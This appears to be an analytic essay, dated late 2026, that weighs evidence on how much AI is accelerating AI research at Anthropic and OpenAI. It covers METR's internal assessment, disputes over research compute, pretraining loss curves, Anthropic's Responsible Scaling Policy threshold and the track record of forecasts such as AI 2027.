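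In the extreme case, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Infinitely fast coding would then only double the time researchers have for everything else, so they could use only twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence against this case. But that follows only if all the code staff write is worth their time, which Cadillac tasks make doubtful.

AI probably also speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten of the developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

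Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that half of the remaining code might have very little value. The increase in useful code would then be closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula converts that to an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Anthropic's codebase also includes products for customers, so some of the extra code may not help research.

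With Greenblatt's weights for labour and research compute, even a 2.83-fold uplift would make research only about 1.8 times as fast on the same chips.

### Which evidence says most about research speed

Randomised trials are the best way to measure how AI changes coding speed, because the same people work with and without it, but they are the weakest evidence on research speed. METR's trials timed separate tasks on open-source software, and how long a developer takes on such a task shows little about how well a researcher chooses experiments.

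Surveys rank first because they can cover the value of everything a researcher does, although their answers are the least reliable. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more value employees produce with AI. They may have a better overview than employees judging their own work. Even a perfect answer would leave out the research that AI systems do by themselves and any changes in how a company organises its work.

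Work records cover real work inside an AI company, but anyone analysing them has to assume how much each piece of work is worth. They are still useful for checking surveys. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's researchers estimated their gain at about fourfold, the company's code output per person was 5.8 times its earlier level. Kwa's simple formula converts that into a 2.4-fold gain from coding. For the total gain to be fourfold, AI would also have had to make the non-coding half of their work about 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because staff listed judgement among the model's main weaknesses.

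A trial that randomly gave research teams different amounts of AI help, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes, would be better than any of these because it could compare the teams' discoveries instead of their coding speed. METR has suggested a similar trial for individuals, which would ask people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI at work for a month, then take it away from some of them.

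## What has been measured inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Another way to test whether AI is speeding up AI research is to check whether the resulting models have begun to improve faster. Until November 2026, people outside the companies could check this only with released models. That month METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal records, and within another month OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a history of their models' pretraining loss.

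### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, but did not pay it.

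*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor got the chance to. METR worked from scores and records that Anthropic supplied. It chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text.

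METR disclosed that Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it all might still disagree. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

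Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. METR said it would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could date models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access to them, which puts unreleased and public models on one timeline. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

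That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A capability index has no natural unit, so whether the latest ten-point gain is as large as an earlier one depends partly on what the analyst assumes about task difficulty. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the published scores can't be used to tell which is right.

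The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also went through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look more impressive by comparison.

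The public data are therefore better evidence for some acceleration than for a doubling. METR's confidence in the higher figure rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine, and it said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. This is a subjective estimate, not a figure calculated from a published formula. METR made it after weighing the internal data and the interviews and considering what else could have made progress faster.

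METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun growing fast enough to explain the change. It judged that causes other than AI assistance probably had a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but that by October 2026 AI was the main reason progress was still fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the conclusion about October 2026. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

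Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that testing an idea used to require a day or two of programming, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic blacked out, disclosing only that it had nothing to do with AI. METR called its judgement substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence would support 80% much better than, say, 60%.

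### Tadepalli's case for a smaller share

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR left out an important cause. METR accounted for faster growth in training compute but not in research compute, the chips researchers use to test their ideas.

The argument uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute. Suppose AI makes every researcher $K$ times as productive. On the same chips, software progress becomes $K^{0.55}$ times as fast. But the researchers now have many more ideas waiting for a test, so each additional chip is worth more to the company than before. If additional chips cost no more than earlier ones, the company should keep adding them until it again has the old amount of compute for each unit of research labour. Research compute then grows $K$-fold too, and progress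 speeds up by

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

Measured in doublings, AI accounts for 55% of this and research compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarises the later steps, says Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. That gives AI 44% and research compute 36%, and leaves 20% for other causes, as in METR's estimate. If the pace doubles, these shares mean that AI assistance multiplies it by about 1.36, research compute by 1.28 and everything else by 1.15.

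Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher said that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. But METR foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the next twelve months. Tadepalli doesn't regard this as a contradiction, because a company that can add research compute won't run short of it.

Tadepalli concedes that the assumption about cost is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips, or take them away from training and from paying customers, and either may get more expensive the further it goes. It would then add less research compute than the simple argument predicts. If it makes only a fraction $x$ of the full adjustment, again counted in doublings, then AI's share of what AI and research compute achieve together is

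$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45x}$$

With the full adjustment, AI's share is 55%. For the share to reach 80%, $x$ has to be about 0.31, which means Anthropic would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli calculates that this would happen if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, but would be "shocked" if a leading company were that slow to move its chips around. If labour and compute are also harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

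The weights matter at least as much. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on the specific equation. But if labour has a weight of 0.7, which Greenblatt considered plausible, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 56%. The share falls below half only if the weight is under about 0.63. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that the true weight is lower. At 0.3, AI's share would be 24%.

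This is a calculation of what a sensible company would do, not a measurement of what Anthropic did. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how fast its research compute grew.

Part of the disagreement would remain even then, because 80% and 44% can both be right. If Anthropic added research chips only because AI had given its staff more to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the result. Tadepalli's smaller figure is closer to what AI assistance would bring if research compute could not grow in response, for example because of a regulation, so it is the better guide to a software loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

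### How much faster the researchers must be

The same question about chips affects how much labour must speed up to double the overall pace of progress. Because larger training runs also drive progress, Cotra estimates that software progress would have to become about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace by itself. Cotra then gives labour and research compute equal weights and assumes that research compute keeps growing at its old rate. Under those assumptions, the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.

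Even that would only start the faster pace, not sustain it. Researchers who make progress twice as fast also use up the easy improvements twice as fast, while the company's human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide a larger and larger boost to keep the pace up. Cotra thinks that after several months AI may need to make researchers about ten times as fast, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

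Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer, which Cotra finds striking. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew in step with AI's help, the starting figure is much lower. Labour and compute would both have to rise only two- to threefold for software progress to rise by as much. That would agree well with Kwa's July estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. A doubled pace of progress is therefore compatible with researchers working either three or ten times as fast, and the chat polls are too weak to show which is right.

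### A jump or a steeper climb

A single large advance can look like an acceleration. Suppose a capability index has been rising 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 10. The index rises 25 points that year, about 1.7 times as much as usual, but then goes back to rising 15 points a year, so the pace of research has not permanently increased.

Some people read the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models this way. Mythos is a new family above the company's Opus models, and the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far better than anything before it. But Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done "without meaningful assistance" from the models of the time, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by the user andsoitis. It said it would keep watching for signs that AI was contributing.

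Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. The main evidence against this is the unreleased models, whose scores kept climbing after Mythos Preview instead of returning to the old slope. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

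The jump and the steeper climb can also both be real. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. On this reading, progress ran at about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and reached twice that speed only recently. Allowing for the jump lowers METR's estimate but still leaves an acceleration.

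The internal models may add less new information than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one underlying model. The internal models in METR's chart include Model 2, which, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has no plans to release.

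Mythos Preview can't explain an acceleration that began in October 2025, because a model can't help build its successor until researchers have access to it, have learned to use it well, and have trained a new model with what they found. Either an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, started the acceleration, or the first months had another cause, as METR also believes. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for an early version of Mythos Preview to have an effect, the later slope came out slightly steeper, at 1.69 times the earlier one. Better pretraining methods probably take even longer to show up in a finished model, perhaps three to six months.

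The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in late 2026 on a running page of comments, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar that year. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, a change visible in the ordinary ECI without internal data. If AI coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best scores should now be rising four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't. Each company has sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have been later to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

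This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of the acceleration, and it is compatible with METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's claim about October 2026. A change in training methods should make the line steeper but still straight, while a feedback loop should make it bend upwards. A year of noisy scores is too little data to distinguish the two. Even a longer straight line would not settle the question because, as dprkay suggests, people build new benchmarks in response to new models, and this might make an index look straighter than progress is.

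### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures cover only the first stage of training, but they show a much sharper break in the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

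A loss of 0.91, about GPT-4's level, means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 40%. At a loss of 0.76, about the lowest OpenAI has published, that probability is 47%.

Improvement before 2026 was slow on average, but it was uneven. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of it came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Loss then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz dates the new improvement to GPT-5.3, and sees a huge gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gain to the next internal model. Much of the sevenfold ratio is therefore due to the lack of progress in the years before the new improvement.

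The measurements are also open to some doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one tends to produce fewer and longer pieces, and longer pieces are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the loss curve would look flatter before 2026 than it should, although the change wouldn't explain why loss has fallen since. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

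AI help with research is one possible reason for the bend in METR's line. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary one. OpenAI's attempts to train at a larger scale are widely thought to have failed for about two years. Then, around March 2026, almost exactly where the line bends, came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

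In this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods during the standstill but could not get them into a working large model. Once they solved the problem, two years of improvements arrived together. The company had also accumulated far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 were probably five or six months apart, which is enough time for a very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened but considers it the explanation that others have to improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

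gw's account is the simpler one for the data so far, because a backlog explains both the long standstill and the sudden fall, while AI assistance explains only the fall. But a backlog runs out, so if loss is still falling at 0.15 a year after several more generations of models, a backlog of human research will be a much weaker explanation. AI may also have helped OpenAI's engineers clear the backlog, and we can't tell how much from a curve of 13 models.

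### Why finished models show no such break

METR found no break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI, though one might expect finished models to improve faster if pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

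In Techkoll's summary of their idea, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it. A model that reasons through a problem over thousands of words can do better than one with the same pretraining that answers immediately. Both indexes let models write at length, so a company can raise its scores by improving either ability.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning. METR suggests that the balance between gains from pretraining and gains from reasoning has changed over time. If reasoning brought most of the gains until 2025 and pretraining has brought more of them since, finished models could have improved at a fairly steady rate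 even while pretraining loss stayed flat and then fell.

This is plausible, but it makes the break in loss weaker evidence for a strong feedback loop. A loop that speeds up research as a whole should eventually raise the total rate of progress, not just move progress from one stage of training to another. The indexes could also be missing some of the gains from better pretraining, because the improved base models may need months of reinforcement learning before their full value shows.

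### Anthropic's own curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values.

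The contrast fits gw's explanation. Both companies have given their researchers strong AI models, but only OpenAI had a long standstill in pretraining to recover from, and OpenAI has the sharper break. Anthropic's milder acceleration is harder to attribute to a backlog, so it may be the better place to look for an effect of AI on pretraining research. But the effect might not appear there because, by Kaplan's account, large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable, on the ECI among other measures, with almost no change in loss.

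### When Anthropic considers the acceleration dramatic

Anthropic has to interpret such evidence because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress in capabilities to be twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

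Anthropic's risk report of 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July, put the company just short of this. The report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The models had become too good for the company's best task-based tests to measure their limits. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

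METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the main indicators in the private report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it determined whether Anthropic reported being above or below the threshold.

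METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In May, METR had made a related objection to the February report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

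Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November, it said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

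The policy allows this because it treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one. Anthropic therefore did not have to claim that its current models had already doubled the pace, which would have been hard to establish. The policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR's baseline includes a slow stretch, so METR's factor of 1.9 might be lower by the policy's standard. Tadepalli's argument raises a further problem with the second condition. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the policy as Cotra describes it doesn't make clear whether the resulting progress counts as due to AI or to compute.

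## What forecasters expected, and how the forecasts have fared

Anthropic based its November announcement partly on what it expected from future models. Forecasters have published predictions about automated AI research for years, and enough time has passed to check some of them against what happened.

### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation needed from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and arrived at a median date of 2050. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), also by Cotra, moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

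The most important reason was the automation of AI research. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need to do nearly everything a remote employee can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, Cotra thought a model that automated most of machine learning research would be enough, because it could soon help build systems that do the rest. In Cotra's example, people would need ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist, but only about one year if AI made the field ten times as fast.

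Cotra also changed the method for forecasting progress in algorithms and the price of computing. The 2020 report extended past trends in both. The update based its forecasts on research effort, which could grow faster than before if early AI products attracted investment and AI did some of the research. Separately, Cotra found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as the report assumed. This one-time correction had nothing to do with AI designing chips.

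Cotra saw slow deployment as evidence in the opposite direction. She was surprised that so few companies were selling useful products based on language models, and took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they had seemed or harder to turn into economic value. A reader suggested that large companies were holding models back for fear of a scandal, which would make the slow deployment a release delay. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after Cotra's update. Another reader objected that the 2020 report had left out regulation, which might matter more than anything it included.

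Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* scores Cotra's 2020 forecast. Cotra was close on spending and on the computation a dollar buys, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a gain of less than fourfold and the real one to 243-fold. OpenAI's data on image recognition had suggested about 68% a year, but Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Most of the error can't be due to AI doing research, since AI gave researchers little help until the last part of the period.

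Other forecasters did not clearly do better. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to estimate several quantities in Cotra's model. Hadshar and the institute found that the model gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 with these estimates, compared with about 46% by 2050 with Cotra's own. By 2023 some of the superforecasters' estimates already looked wrong, even though the superforecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra.

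### Asking about a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters directly about AI research automation. The study had only 18 participants: ten superforecasters and eight experts in forecasting AI, five of whom had a relevant advanced degree or machine learning research experience.

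The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. For a yes, effective compute had to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the later two.

Under the study's definition of effective compute, a team would have about three months to adapt older algorithms to the extra computation. A hypothetical panel of experts would use economic value, rather than pretraining loss, to judge whether two models were equally good.

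The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements after pretraining were the most likely to speed up, and neither expected much faster growth in physical computation. Davidson and Houlden gave a similar compression of progress a 60% chance, but that figure is not comparable because their simulation starts with AI that can already replace every researcher.

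METR then asked participants to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. METR concluded that seeing such an ability would resolve most of the disagreement. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters doubted it even then.

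The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, with indicators such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, which they expected to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events.

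Nobody can score the main forecast yet. METR later estimated a roughly twofold pace at Anthropic, but that estimate covers one company, uses capability scores instead of effective compute, and has a different baseline period. The forecast question would also resolve as yes if progress accelerated for any reason, so that result would not prove that AI research automation was responsible.

### The AI Futures Project's model

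The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within about three years. The group now maintains a mathematical model and updates its forecasts every few months. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost all mental work, and then superintelligence.

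The model estimates how many coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute, and combines the work of people and AI agents into one amount of coding labour. That labour and the available research compute determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, determines how much progress each experiment brings. Better software then raises effective compute, which automates more of the coding and improves AI's own research taste. In the latest version, improvements help only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

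The hardest part is deciding how capable an Automated Coder must be. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* relied on METR's time horizon, adding the condition that AI must work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. But nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without engineers. The AI Futures Project now prefers to use coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast engineers work with AI. In a simplified version of the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals:

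$$\text{months left} = d \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Here $d$ is the doubling time in months, $U_{\text{now}}$ is the current uplift and $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, chose median values of 5 months, 2-fold and 20-fold. These give 21 months, or roughly spring 2028 counting from mid-2026. The table shows how much the result depends on the current uplift and its doubling time.

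| Current coding uplift | Months left if $d = 3.6$ | Months left if $d = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |

The lowest uplift is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, based on METR's second trial with developers, and the highest comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The shorter doubling time is also based on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months, but the AI Futures Project used a longer time because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. The surveys also covered different groups of staff, and the 1.25 is a median while the 4 is a geometric mean.

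Even a constant exaggeration by staff matters, because the formula subtracts 1 from the uplift, though the AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration wouldn't much affect the trend unless it was getting worse. If staff always overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the reported uplift of 1.25 was actually about 0.83, a slowdown. Subtracting 1 then gives a negative number, which the formula can't use as a starting point.

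The project also makes forecasts from time horizons and from the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo finds the agreement striking, but the methods share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, and the same few people chose the uncertain inputs. They tried to make these choices without looking at the results, though Eli Lifland had seen the simplified model's output before choosing the inputs for uplift.

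The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The next update shortened the group's timelines slightly further. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

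### AI 2027's speed-ups against the evidence

In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress at the leading company 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of the year, and three times as fast in January 2027.

In early 2026, the real speed-up in algorithmic progress was probably smaller than the scenario's factor of 1.5. Todd reasoned that if AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, that means algorithms were improving about 1.3 times as fast.

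For October, the answer depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. METR's estimate of 80%, counted in doublings, implies AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If a third of progress normally comes from larger training runs, algorithms must have improved about 2.1 times as fast, which matches the scenario. On the same assumption, Tadepalli's 44% implies algorithms improved about 1.5 times as fast, which would put reality most of a year behind the scenario.

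Mowshowitz thinks the twofold pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of its speed across many measures. Research uplift was among the slowest measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. An earlier grading of the predictions for 2025 had produced a figure of about 65%. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the group dropped some of the older predictions in between.

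According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the scenario's writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story, so a low grade for the scenario does not necessarily mean that their forecast failed.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. If METR's central estimate is right, both forecasts were clearly too low. Greenblatt's was closer if it referred to the direct effect of AI assistance, which Tadepalli calculates at about 1.36 times. METR's finding should have been less surprising by November than it would have been in January, because six weeks before the finding, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

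Greenblatt began revising related forecasts well before then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, having previously expected it to be slightly slower.

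The main surprise was how well AI handled large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. An AI system can write a set of tests and keep improving its program until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Greenblatt estimated that AI could complete half of such jobs even when they would take a person between a month and several years. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on these jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. However, much AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement. When Greenblatt had AI try to improve something already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because its ideas were poor and it chose badly among them.

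METR's staff had expected little acceleration, but after the assessment they estimated it at about twofold. Cotra, who now works at METR, had found signs of faster progress in August. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that Cotra had made in January, five with about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five with about 20%. AI had already met two of the likelier predictions by beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also arguably met one of the unlikely ones by producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, and noted that AI tends to do better on tasks that are easy to specify.

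Accuracy over a single year is weak evidence of who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later.

### Full automation in 2027?

After METR's assessment, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI was doing. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's projection that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The projection assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as readily as the work it already does. If the remaining work depends more on judgement, AI's share could level off before research is fully automated.

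Kokotajlo's extrapolation compares actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Because progress in the scenario keeps accelerating, real progress would have to accelerate too for the percentage to stay the same. The method therefore assumes much of the feedback loop whose strength is in question. Even with an Automated Coder, people would still have to choose the experiments.

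The most important disagreement behind these dates is probably about research taste. In spring 2026 Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years away from matching the best researchers at getting results from expensive experiments. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that show Claude Opus 5 equalling expert humans on tests of research taste. These results make a wait of several years less certain, but they don't refute Greenblatt, because the tests used tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best.

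Greenblatt's median date for AI research parity was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030. Parity is the point at which a company would be better off losing its human researchers than going back to 2020-era AI. Both expected parity to come later in the physical work that AI depends on, such as mining, construction and making chips. Cotra's median for that was mid-2032, while Greenblatt's, which also required parity in warfare, was late 2034.

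Slower growth in training compute could break the trend even if AI's research taste improves quickly. Greenblatt expected compute growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip production reached its limits or investors became less willing to pay.

None of these forecasts fully accounts for deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. Greenblatt's forecasts account for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI down.

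## Whether AI makes computing cheaper

AI could make computation cheaper and so delay the slowdown in the growth of computing power that Greenblatt expected. It can do this in four ways, which differ mostly in how long it takes before anyone benefits.

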